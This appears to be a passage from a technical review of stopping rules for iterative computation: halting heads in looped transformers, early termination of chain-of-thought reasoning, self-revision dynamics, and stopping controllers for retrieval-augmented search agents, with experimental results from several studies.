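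Recovery depended on replacing the old answer. When Illouz continued a failed run but randomised only the hidden vector that holds the model's intermediate reasoning, recovery was 74% and 19%, hardly better than leaving the vector unchanged. The network largely rebuilds its reasoning from the puzzle and the current answer, so a wrong answer soon restores the reasoning that produced it.

With up to 64 restarts, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 85.9% to 99.4%, using about twice the average compute of a normal run. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, it rose from 68.8% to 85.6%, using about seven times the compute. These gains depend on the head's accuracy, because each restart is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted first.

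### The path of the state and the exit rule

In 2025, developers also added halting heads to language models of a practical size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that pass each token through the same layers up to four times. Ouro has a PonderNet-type halting head, called an exit gate. The developers first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate to predict whether another pass would reduce the prediction loss.

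Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, argue that under joint training, a gate's probabilities $p_t$ determine where the network stops and also weight the loss at each pass. If the gate puts little probability on pass 2, training does little to improve the prediction there, so stopping at that pass remains a bad choice. A poor result can therefore come from the exit rule, the sequence of states it chooses from, or both.

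To separate these causes, Popescu and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations, allowing six passes. Some networks were trained with a gate, and others without one, using fixed loss weights that favoured early passes. The networks without a gate used a simple confidence signal to decide when to exit, the margin between the scores of the two most likely answers. The table gives the average number of passes needed to reach each level of accuracy.

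| Training | Exit rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Fixed weights | Same number of passes for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Simple gate | Gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Larger gate | Gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

The gated networks needed more passes to reach 95% accuracy than a network with fixed weights and no adaptive stopping. Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on a network trained with one. The problem was therefore mainly in the states that joint training had produced. One jointly trained network reached only 76.1% accuracy even after all six passes, compared with 100% for a network trained with fixed weights.

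Popescu and colleagues also tested convergence readouts, which compare one pass with the previous one. If $h_t$ is the hidden vector after pass $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution over answers, common choices are

$$\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|, \qquad \cos(h_t,h_{t-1}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}).$$

All of them need at least two passes. On the arithmetic problems, a rule based on how much the hidden vector moved used an average of 5.80 of the six passes and took longer than using no rule. The margin rule averaged 1.26 passes with no loss of accuracy. The hidden vector evidently keeps changing long after the answer is right, unlike in the solved Sudokus. Even the margin rule made the network only 1.29 times as fast, because the repeated layers account for only part of the running time.

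The gate did better on Ouro, where Popescu and colleagues compared it with the best simple readout on six benchmarks and both model sizes. The readout was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons, used fewer passes in seven, and had both advantages in three. Most of the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point, and no single readout was best in every comparison. Eight of the 12 chosen readouts measured change in the hidden vector. The researchers could not retrain Ouro, so they compared only exit rules and could not test whether different training would have produced better states.

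In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) offer some evidence in the gate's favour. They adapted Ouro-1.4B to choose between listed options and trained it to run for eight passes, leaving the gate unchanged. Using the gate to stop early kept accuracy at the eight-pass level of 72.0% and took 4.5 passes on average. But a fixed budget of four passes gave 71.6%, so the gate had little room to improve on a budget. They also found that the model's confidence kept rising after its answers had settled, and matched its accuracy best around the third pass. A fixed confidence threshold therefore becomes easier to cross in later passes even if the answer is no more likely to be right.

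### Predicted passes and actual passes

Developers often report a halting head's savings as an average number of passes per token. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, tested whether that number matches the computation a model performs. They trained language models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with up to eight passes and three random seeds for most configurations. Their results for the 370-million-parameter models show three separate quantities.

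| Training loss | Passes the head predicts | Passes the exit rule runs | Passes a batch of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss on an average of all passes | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| A separate loss for each pass, with a strong prior | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first row uses a 90% threshold and reproduces the four-pass example on a larger scale. On average, the heads predicted a stop before the fourth pass, but for most tokens they assigned more than 10% of the probability to the last pass. The second row uses a 30% threshold, and the exit rule stops sooner than the head's average implies.

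Lowering the threshold did not fix the models in the first row. Their training had scored only a weighted average of the eight states, as Adaptive Computation Time does, and never the single state that a stopped token's prediction must come from. When Wu and colleagues ran all eight passes but read only the last state, the models became about 0.2 bits per byte worse, compared with a difference of 0.24 between their smallest and largest models. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

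Scoring every pass separately fixed this problem but did not by itself make the models stop early. With a weak prior, they ran more than six of the eight passes even at a 5% threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that Popescu and colleagues described, in which training improves only the passes to which the head already gives high probability. They fixed this by raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, which forced the head to put more probability on early passes and so made those passes usable. A strong prior did not help the models trained on an average.

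With both changes, the models scored about 0.02 bits per byte better than a model without a halting head that ran the same number of passes. About two-fifths of this lead came from giving more passes to the tokens that needed them, since that much disappeared when Wu and colleagues shuffled the chosen numbers of passes among the tokens. Most of the rest arose because the comparison model had rarely trained on so few passes. After they retrained it on shorter runs, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size.

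*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a similar test to Ouro, comparing depths chosen by the gate with the same mix of depths assigned at random. The gate's choices gave higher accuracy in only one case, 88% against 86.1%, a difference of less than one question on a 50-question test.

Most of the remaining gain disappears when a server handles many texts at once, because a batch has to keep running until its slowest token stops. If nine tokens in ten need two passes and the tenth needs four, the average token needs 2.2 passes. But a batch of 32 independent tokens contains at least one slow token 97% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{32}$), so the average batch runs 3.9 passes.

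Tokens in the 370-million-parameter model averaged 2.8 passes, but batches of 32 averaged 4.4. The model's lead fell from 0.022 to 0.001 bits per byte when it was compared with a headless model that also ran 4.4 passes. Wu and colleagues found that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro skipped about 10% of its passes when counted token by token, but only about 1% in batches of 32 tokens. One possible solution, which they did not test, is to replace a stopped token with a token from another text, much as a new Sudoku fills a free slot during training.

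Handling one text at a time avoids the wait, but tokens that stop early leave gaps in the stored results. At each pass, later tokens look up results from earlier tokens, and a token that stopped after pass 3 has none for passes 4 to 8. With those gaps, the 370-million-parameter model was 0.035 bits per byte worse than the headless model. When copies of the token's last results filled the gaps, it was 0.020 better. It still did not beat a model trained to always run about three passes.

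Developers can estimate the possible gain from a halting head before they train one. If stopping early never improves a prediction, a head can gain at most the quality that a model without one loses by running fewer passes. For these models, that limit was about 0.03 bits per byte for single texts and 0.01 for batches of 32. The Sudoku results suggest that a head could gain more on tasks where later passes matter more.

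### How threshold selection changes the result

In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) found that Ouro's released code saves no passes, because it computes every pass for every token and then uses the gate to choose which result to read. To compare stopping rules, Pagadala adapted the gate to make one decision per question and counted the passes after that decision as saved. The savings are therefore estimates from complete runs. In a check on 600 questions, actually stopping the model early gave the same answers and stopping points.

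Pagadala compared the gate with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen Ouro-1.4B to predict whether the current answer would stay the same through all later passes. Pagadala chose thresholds for both on 20,250 development questions and fixed the analysis before running it once on 8,517 unseen questions. The main comparison used 4,750 of these, from three benchmarks.

Pagadala selected the thresholds under two rules, each time choosing the qualifying threshold with the largest saving. Under the looser rule, a threshold qualified if it reduced accuracy on the development questions by at most one percentage point. The stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated range for that loss to be at most one point.

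| Selection rule | Passes saved by the probe | Passes saved by the gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 33.7% | 35.9% | −2.2 points |
| Stricter | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |

The gate saves more under the looser rule, but the probe saves more under the stricter one, and the uncertainty intervals exclude zero in both cases. Both methods had to stop later under the stricter rule, but the gate's saving shrank more. Neither row compares the methods at equal accuracy. Under the stricter rule, the probe reduced accuracy by 0.39 percentage points on average and the gate by 0.08, so the probe's larger saving came partly from using more of the permitted loss.

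The looser rule also failed to limit losses as intended. Of the six thresholds it selected, one for each method on each benchmark, five lost more than one point on the unseen questions. This was predictable, because the rule chose the best of up to 204 candidates on the same data used to judge them. The stricter rule kept all losses below one point, but it does not correct for the number of candidates either and lacks a formal guarantee like that of *Learn then Test*.

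The trained probe was not clearly better than measuring how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous pass. The difference in passes saved was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The probe also transferred badly to one of two benchmarks not used to develop it. On Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, it stopped early on most questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy, while Ouro's gate stayed within the one-point limit.

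## Shortening and prolonging reasoning that takes in no new evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model receives no new information after reading the question, so every step is consolidation, as in a looped network. But researchers can read the chain of thought, cut it short, make it longer or ask the model to revise its answer. These experiments test what further consolidation does to an answer when no new document can help or mislead the model.

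### Locating the first correct answer

The basic method is to cut a finished trace at successive points and force the model to answer at each one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut after every line break. They then add a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer, and the start of an answer box for it to complete. The earliest cut that produces the right answer marks the point where the model could have stopped. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the full trace also ends with the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it ends with a wrong one.

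VL-Rethinker, one of the models tested, answered 82.4% of a set of questions about diagrams correctly with no reasoning and 83.6% after its full reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer would have given 90.7%. This oracle stop can never do worse than the full trace, and the 7.1-point gap is the share of runs that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one.

Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at three points would pick the right one at least once 58% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions. They found it in 11% of those questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. This is a reasonable argument, but the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

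Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, extract 16 answers at each cut to reduce the role of luck. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and coding questions, with 16 traces per question and cuts about every 256 tokens. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and the full trace was 9.0 percentage points less accurate than the peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 79% of tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17 points.

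Part of that measured loss probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy estimates. The average trace had about 8,300 tokens, which gives roughly 33 places to measure. If the true accuracy were 50% at all of them, the highest of 33 independent estimates, each based on 16 answers, would average about 75%. A trace whose accuracy never changed would therefore seem to lose 25 points. The effect is much smaller where a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which may help explain the small loss on MATH-500.

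Guan and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring cuts doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't select a peak. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that changed it, the share that lowered it grew as the trace went on, and in some of the later stretches more steps lowered accuracy than raised it.

Another approach, used in *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026), is to find the first place where a reasoning trace derives its final answer, right or wrong, which requires no answer key. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure and found that five models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025), models typically reached their answer to mathematics problems after about 60% of the steps.

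This approach can measure wasted reasoning but not the harm done by reasoning for too long. If a model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one, the method records when the wrong one first appears. It also relies on hindsight, since a model that has just written its eventual answer for the first time may still be considering others.

Forcing an answer also changes the run. The added text implies that the model has finished reasoning, so the forced answer may differ from what the model would have concluded at that point. Nagle and colleagues note that it occasionally differs from the answer in the trace where they cut it. The method also needs tasks with short answers that researchers can check, and most of these experiments use mathematics, so they provide little evidence about essays or open-ended advice.

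### Rules that cut reasoning short

A usable rule has to find the stopping point while the model is still writing. TERMINATOR trains a small network to predict from the model's hidden state, after every token, whether the final answer has already appeared. It stops the reasoning when more than half of the last ten predictions are positive. To make the training labels, Nagle and colleagues collected about 110,000 traces per model and had another language model mark where each final answer first appeared. The marking failed for about a quarter of the Qwen3-8B traces, which tended to be the longer ones.

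Min and colleagues use a different signal, redundancy, in a system called PUMA:

1. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before it and flags the step if it seems to add nothing new.
2. At a flagged step, PUMA extracts a forced answer and its confidence, then lets the reasoning continue to the next flagged step and does the same again.
3. It stops if the two answers match, the first had a confidence above 0.98 and the second was not noticeably less confident.
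4. If a long trace keeps repeating itself without passing these checks, a fallback rule can stop it at a lower confidence of 0.8.

The table shows average accuracy with and without each rule. The two papers used different benchmarks and averaged token savings differently, so the PUMA rows are not directly comparable with the TERMINATOR rows.

| Rule | Model | Full reasoning | Stopped early | Tokens saved |
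|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 60.2% | 36% |
| PUMA | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 64.7% | 20% |
| PUMA | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 82.5% | 28% |
| TERMINATOR | Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 77.9% | 32% |
| TERMINATOR | Qwen3-14B | 82.3% | 80.4% | 31% |
| TERMINATOR | Ministral-3-8B | 86.6% | 80.7% | 35% |
| TERMINATOR | Ministral-3-14B | 85.4% | 83.4% | 36% |

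*When Is Thinking Enough?* has the model check whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, which shortened Qwen3 models' reasoning by 29–35% with little loss of accuracy. *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses optimal stopping theory to train a policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs a penalty for the extra tokens.

Stopping just because the answer repeats works badly. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops when consecutive forced answers agree. It saved 91% of the tokens but cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. Models evidently repeat early wrong answers too often for agreement alone to be a good sign that they have finished.

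Min and colleagues also found that removing the redundancy detector and running the answer checks at every step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%. The more frequent checks forced 3.3 times as many answers, which gave the model more chances to stop at a wrong one.

Forcing an answer also uses tokens. DEER, an earlier rule that stops once confidence in a forced answer is high enough, used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning when Min and colleagues ran it with the Nemotron model on GPQA. PUMA kept this overhead low by checking selectively, and made two DeepSeek models 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast on average.

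The monitor's extra computation is unnecessary if the model learns to stop by itself. Min and colleagues used PUMA's stopping points to train the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, after which it used 35% fewer tokens without any monitor. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 63.0% to 67.0%.

### The cost falls on hard problems

PUMA's small gains in the table depend on how Min and colleagues average their results. They weight five benchmarks equally, including two sets of only 30 problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on one of these sets, or three problems, and three points on the other. All three models in the table lost 0.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy on the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. PUMA may well be worth using despite these losses, but the results don't establish that stopping early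 makes answers better.

TERMINATOR's accuracy losses are also concentrated on some benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, stopping early changed accuracy by less than one point for every model. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell for all four models, by 5.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.7 for Qwen3-14B, 3.9 for Ministral-3-14B and about 13 for Ministral-3-8B.

The timing of the answers explains some of this. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's final answer usually appeared early, and TERMINATOR typically stopped six or seven tokens later. It tended to stop too soon only when the answer appeared after the first 70% of the trace, which happened in 7% of runs. On AIME 2025, it tended to stop too soon when the answer appeared in the last fifth of the trace, which happened in 34% of runs. TERMINATOR had learned a signal that works when a model solves the problem quickly and then checks its answer, but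 on the hardest problems the model was still working almost to the end.

When Nagle and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to skip its chain of thought entirely, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 80.7% on MATH-500 and from 74.4% to 22.0% on AIME 2025.

A stopping rule can also save many tokens without preventing the failures that matter most. Caldarella and colleagues found that early stopping cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. In 4,842 traces where the model lost a correct answer, they attributed most of the losses to faulty logic or misreading the image, and only a few to arithmetic. A model may misread an image confidently and without repeating itself, in which case a rule based on either signal would not stop it in time.

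Guan and colleagues ask how much a rule could gain if it knew the measured accuracy at every cut. They compare deciding in advance whether to reason at all, choosing a token budget for each question, and choosing a stopping point for each trace. Choosing a stopping point for each trace performs best, but the set-up guarantees this because a rule that can stop each trace anywhere can imitate the other two. A more informative finding is that two traces by the same model on the same question differed, on average, by 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after accuracy peaked. Some of this difference is measurement noise, but it suggests that a budget based on the question alone would often stop reasoning in the wrong place.

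### Making a model reason for longer

Comparing long reasoning traces with short ones can't establish that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower on problems where the model R1-32B wrote more. Among 312 long traces, the 71% in which the model explicitly reconsidered its answer were 12% less accurate than the rest. Reconsidering may have caused some of those errors, but harder problems also give a model more reason to reconsider.

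Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used two better designs in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the first, they set the amount of reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" combined with a token limit, or with the model's own effort setting. In the second, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The second design prevents differences between questions from affecting the comparison, but a run that has gone wrong may still become long because the model is trying to recover. The first design therefore gives stronger evidence that length itself does damage, even though models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

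The researchers built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to fail. The simplest has questions such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, preceded by irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as they raised its reasoning budget. When the irrelevant material was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same on the first version and improved on the second. In the traces, models identify the simple answer and then return to the distracting details.

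In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Showing it 16 students with known grades largely corrected this, so longer reasoning did harm mainly when the model had no such examples.

On logic puzzles, the two designs gave different results. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. When they ranked its own runs by length, the longer runs were consistently less accurate. They suggest that an explicit budget may discourage aimless exploration. Alternatively, the ranking may mostly pick out runs that were already going wrong. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

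In results from 2026, by contrast, more reasoning mostly improved scores on difficult tasks. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models can resolve conflicts between instructions with many levels of authority. GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning effort to 60.9% at high effort. Two Claude models got worse between no effort and low effort, then recovered. With the setting off, they had reasoned in their visible answers, but they stopped doing so at low effort. An effort setting therefore doesn't fully control how much a model reasons.

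*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found even larger gains in a test of scientific judgement where agents must notice that a simulator leaves out a physical mechanism. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the missing mechanism in 35% of runs at its default effort, 65% at high effort and 92% at the second-highest setting. The highest setting gave 93%, but 33 of its 198 runs used up their input budget and ended without submitting a result. These agents also collect data, so this is not a pure test of consolidation. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen3.8 wrote about as much by default as Opus did at its highest setting, yet its estimates covered the true value in only 38% of the cases where the physics was wrong.

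None of these 2026 tests used Gema and colleagues' tasks, so they don't show whether current models still fall for the distractors. They do show that longer reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. Whether it helps seems to depend on what is still needed to solve the problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning did not help on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. This fits the view that consolidation can combine facts but can't supply a missing one.

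A model can also produce a long trace without thinking enough about any one idea, because it abandons promising approaches early and starts others. Researchers call this underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between approaches. Here too, difficult problems could cause both the switching and the errors. But if underthinking is common, cutting these traces short would save tokens without fixing the failure, and a larger token budget might only lead to more switching.

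### Revising an answer without feedback

In a self-revision loop, the model gives a complete answer and then receives a prompt to try again. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning this way without outside feedback, and that accuracy could fall. Other researchers found improvements, and a simple model accounts for both results.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use two probabilities that *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had introduced. Let $a$ be the chance that a right answer survives a round of revision, and $b$ the chance that a round repairs a wrong one. If $p_t$ is accuracy after round $t$, then

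$$p_{t+1} = a\,p_t + b\,(1-p_t).$$

Accuracy stops changing when the answers spoiled in a round balance the answers repaired, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

The distance to this limit shrinks by a factor of $a-b$ each round, so

$$p_t = p^* + (a-b)^t\,(p_0-p^*).$$

Suppose $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$. The limit is 0.10/0.15 = 0.667, wherever the system starts.

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
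|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The better system gets worse because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. In its first round, it spoils 5% of its right answers, which lowers its accuracy by 4 points, and repairs 10% of its wrong ones, which raises it by 2. The weaker system loses 2.5 points and gains 5.

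Yang and colleagues tested the model on combinations of eight language models and eight datasets, asking the question again for five rounds. They estimated $a$ and $b$ from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to different levels between 0% and 100%, it converged to the same value each time. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. With "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell towards a limit. This would explain why studies with different prompts disagreed about whether self-correction works.

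In this model, if $a$ is larger than $b$ and both stay constant, accuracy either rises with every round or falls with every round. The most accurate choice is then either no revision or as many rounds as the compute budget allows. To gain from stopping partway, a system needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers.

For example, suppose a check before each revision accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the run ends when the check accepts an answer. With the same $a$ and $b$, the system that starts at 80% finishes at 85.4% instead of falling to 66.7%. The system that starts at 50% finishes at 64.0%, slightly below the 66.7% it would approach by revising forever, because the check accepts some wrong answers before a later round could correct them.

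With a perfect check, the model always keeps right answers, so $a$ becomes 1 and accuracy approaches 100%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by using the answer key to protect correct answers. The halting head of the Tiny Recursive Model is nearly a perfect check for Sudoku, which is why restarting rejected puzzles worked so well. For most questions, a reliable check has to come from outside the model, and Yang and colleagues consider external feedback the more promising direction.

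Their theory assumes that each revision depends only on the latest answer, so it doesn't cover a long chain of thought in which the model can reread everything it has tried. The two probabilities are also averages over a dataset, so the answers to some questions may be well worth revising while others are not, even if average accuracy doesn't change.

More recent systems often confirm their current answer instead of changing it. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) ran deepseek-v4-flash on 100 reasoning questions with a maximum of one, two, three or four rounds. Accuracy was 74%, 74%, 74% and 73%. When allowed more than one round, the model confirmed its answer and stopped early on 82–88% of questions. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a change of several points in accuracy.

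*First Try Matters* (2025) found the same tendency inside chains of thought, where reflection after the first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer. It proposes stopping at the first candidate on most problems and training a classifier to identify the problems worth more reflection.

An accuracy curve can look flat before a system reaches its limit. If $a = 0.995$ and $b = 0.01$, the limit is still 66.7%, but a system that starts at 80% loses only 0.2 points in the first round. Four rounds on 100 questions could not distinguish this decline from no change.

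## Adding a stopping controller to a search agent

A search agent can gain more from another round than a model that only revises its own answer, because a search can find a missing fact. But it may also return a misleading document. Researchers can study this trade-off by leaving the agent unchanged and adding a controller, a separate program that reads the agent's state after each search and decides whether to end the run.

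Luo added a stopping controller to Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. Luo kept the model, prompt, search engine and budget the same, so any change in the results had to come from the stopping decision.

A controller that only shortens runs is easy to test, because the agent behaves as it would have without the controller until the controller stops it. Luo could therefore record each run once, extract a forced answer at every point, and work out where a given judge would first have crossed its threshold. Testing a controller that prolongs runs takes more work, because the recording doesn't show what the agent would have searched for next.

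In Luo's 200 exploratory runs, 27.3% of searches began when the forced answer was already correct. These searches came from 70 questions. On 60 of those questions, the agent still finished with the right answer, so the extra searches only added time. On the other 10, it lost the right answer, and those 10 account for the whole five-point gain from an oracle stop.

A smaller search budget can't produce that gain. Forced answers were right 18.5% of the time with no searches, 34.0% with a budget of one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. Each extra search helped on average, so a controller is useful only if it can identify which questions no longer need another search.

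### Why a better judge made the agent worse

Luo's first trained judge ranked states better than its predecessor but stopped far too readily. It cut the average number of searches from 2.64 to 1.43 and lowered accuracy by five points.

The ranking measure could not detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a run passes through three states, and only the last contains enough to answer the question. A judge that scores them 1, 2 and 3 has ranked them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0 it stops at the first. Subtracting 2.5 from every score would make it stop at the third and leave the ranking unchanged.

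Kieback and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two ways of converting a model's raw confidence into a probability of being right. The method with the smaller average error produced the worse stopping rule, with an F1 score of 57.9 against 59.0. (F1 gives partial credit to answers that share words with the reference answer.) The average includes all errors, but only those that move a state across the threshold affect when the agent stops.

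Luo's agent improved more when the judge learned to list missing information as well as label evidence as sufficient or insufficient. The judge's wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24, and the agent's accuracy recovered from 31.5% to 35.5%, with an average of 2.39 searches.

### A threshold chosen on eleven states

For the main experiment, Luo trained a judge of this second kind on 3,009 states from 900 questions and used another 100 questions to choose its threshold. The threshold had to give a precision of at least 0.90, meaning the forced answer was right in at least 90% of the states where the judge would stop. At the chosen threshold, the judge would have stopped in 11 states, and the forced answer was right in 10 of them, a precision of 0.91. On 800 new questions, precision was only 0.62.

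Ten correct stops out of 11 is weak evidence, because the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.59 to nearly 1. Luo also chose the threshold because it did well on those questions, so luck may have inflated the result. Luo would have needed at least 29 independent stops without an error to be 95% sure that a threshold fixed in advance had a precision above 0.90. Search-R1 also answered 53% of the validation questions correctly but only 45% of the test questions, so the validation questions were probably easier.

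On the test questions, the controller cut searches from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. It ended 69 runs early, and 27 of those stops were unsafe, meaning the forced answer was wrong at that point. Only six questions went from right to wrong, and one went from wrong to right. For most of the other unsafe stops, the agent would have got the question wrong anyway.

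The result met Luo's preset limit of a two-point loss in accuracy, but a controller that rarely acts can easily meet that limit. This one shortened 8.6% of runs, so even if it had turned a fifth of those from correct to incorrect, accuracy would have fallen by only 1.7 points. It made a safe early stop on only 42 of the 294 questions where one was possible.

Overall, the controller saved about 15 searches for each correct answer it lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer matters compared with the time and money spent on searches. Luo's figures also leave out the computation needed to run the judge, a 2-billion-parameter model that must read the state before each further search.

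### Checking the evidence claim by claim

The controller in *HALT* checks the evidence claim by claim, whereas Luo's judge assesses it as a whole. Before the search starts, the controller receives a list of claims, one for each step of reasoning. In each of up to eight rounds, the search agent, Self-Ask, writes a follow-up question, searches for it and answers it. After each round, a small trained verifier compares the new sentences with every claim, and the search ends once every claim has a match.

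The results depend heavily on where the claims come from. Gold claims are taken from the benchmark's notes on which facts a question needs, while generated claims are written by a language model that has seen only the question. For the Lost Gravity question, a gold claim could state that Mack Rides is a German company. A model that generates claims may not know about Mack Rides and would then have to write something vaguer about the manufacturer's country. Gold claims therefore contain part of what the agent is supposed to find, and a deployed system would not have them.

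The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent. A separate model produced the answers from the evidence the agent had collected by each stopping point, so the scores measure that evidence more than the agent's own answers.

| Stopping rule | HotpotQA accuracy | Average rounds | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own stop or budget | 30.6% | 5.71 | 18.2–18.4% | 5.52 |
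| Coverage, gold claims | 29.7% | 3.15 | 19.9% | 3.46 |
| Coverage, generated claims | 30.5% | 4.69 | 18.5% | 4.56 |
| Three rounds for every question | 29.4% | 3.00 | 18.4% | 3.00 |

Gold claims cut the number of rounds by 45% and 37%, compared with 18% and 17% for generated claims. On MuSiQue, the harder set, the cuts were 20% and 2%. Accuracy changed little in any case.

A fixed budget of three rounds did almost as well as the controllers. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the gold-claim controller's, with slightly fewer rounds. The generated-claim controller was 1.1 points more accurate than the fixed budget on that dataset but used over 50% more rounds. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the fixed budget matched the generated-claim controller's accuracy with a third fewer rounds.

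The agent used its full budget on 78–88% of questions, so there was plenty of searching to cut. That figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, because if 78% of runs had used all eight rounds, the average would be above six. The budget may have counted something besides rounds.

### Making an agent continue

A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem. It stopped by itself on nearly every question, often without all the evidence it needed. Judged by gold claims, its evidence was incomplete on 51% of questions in HotpotQA, 64% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 79% in MuSiQue.

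The researchers reran the 511 incomplete HotpotQA runs and did not let the agent stop until every gold claim had a match or the budget ran out. Accuracy on these questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Running the same questions to the full budget gave 31.1%, or about six fewer correct answers, so most of the gain came from searching more. Coverage was therefore mainly useful for finding runs that had stopped too early, and much less useful for deciding when to end the extended runs.

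Accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points on the questions where the extended run reached full coverage, and by 2.7 on the rest. This fits the idea that missing evidence caused the errors, but questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer.

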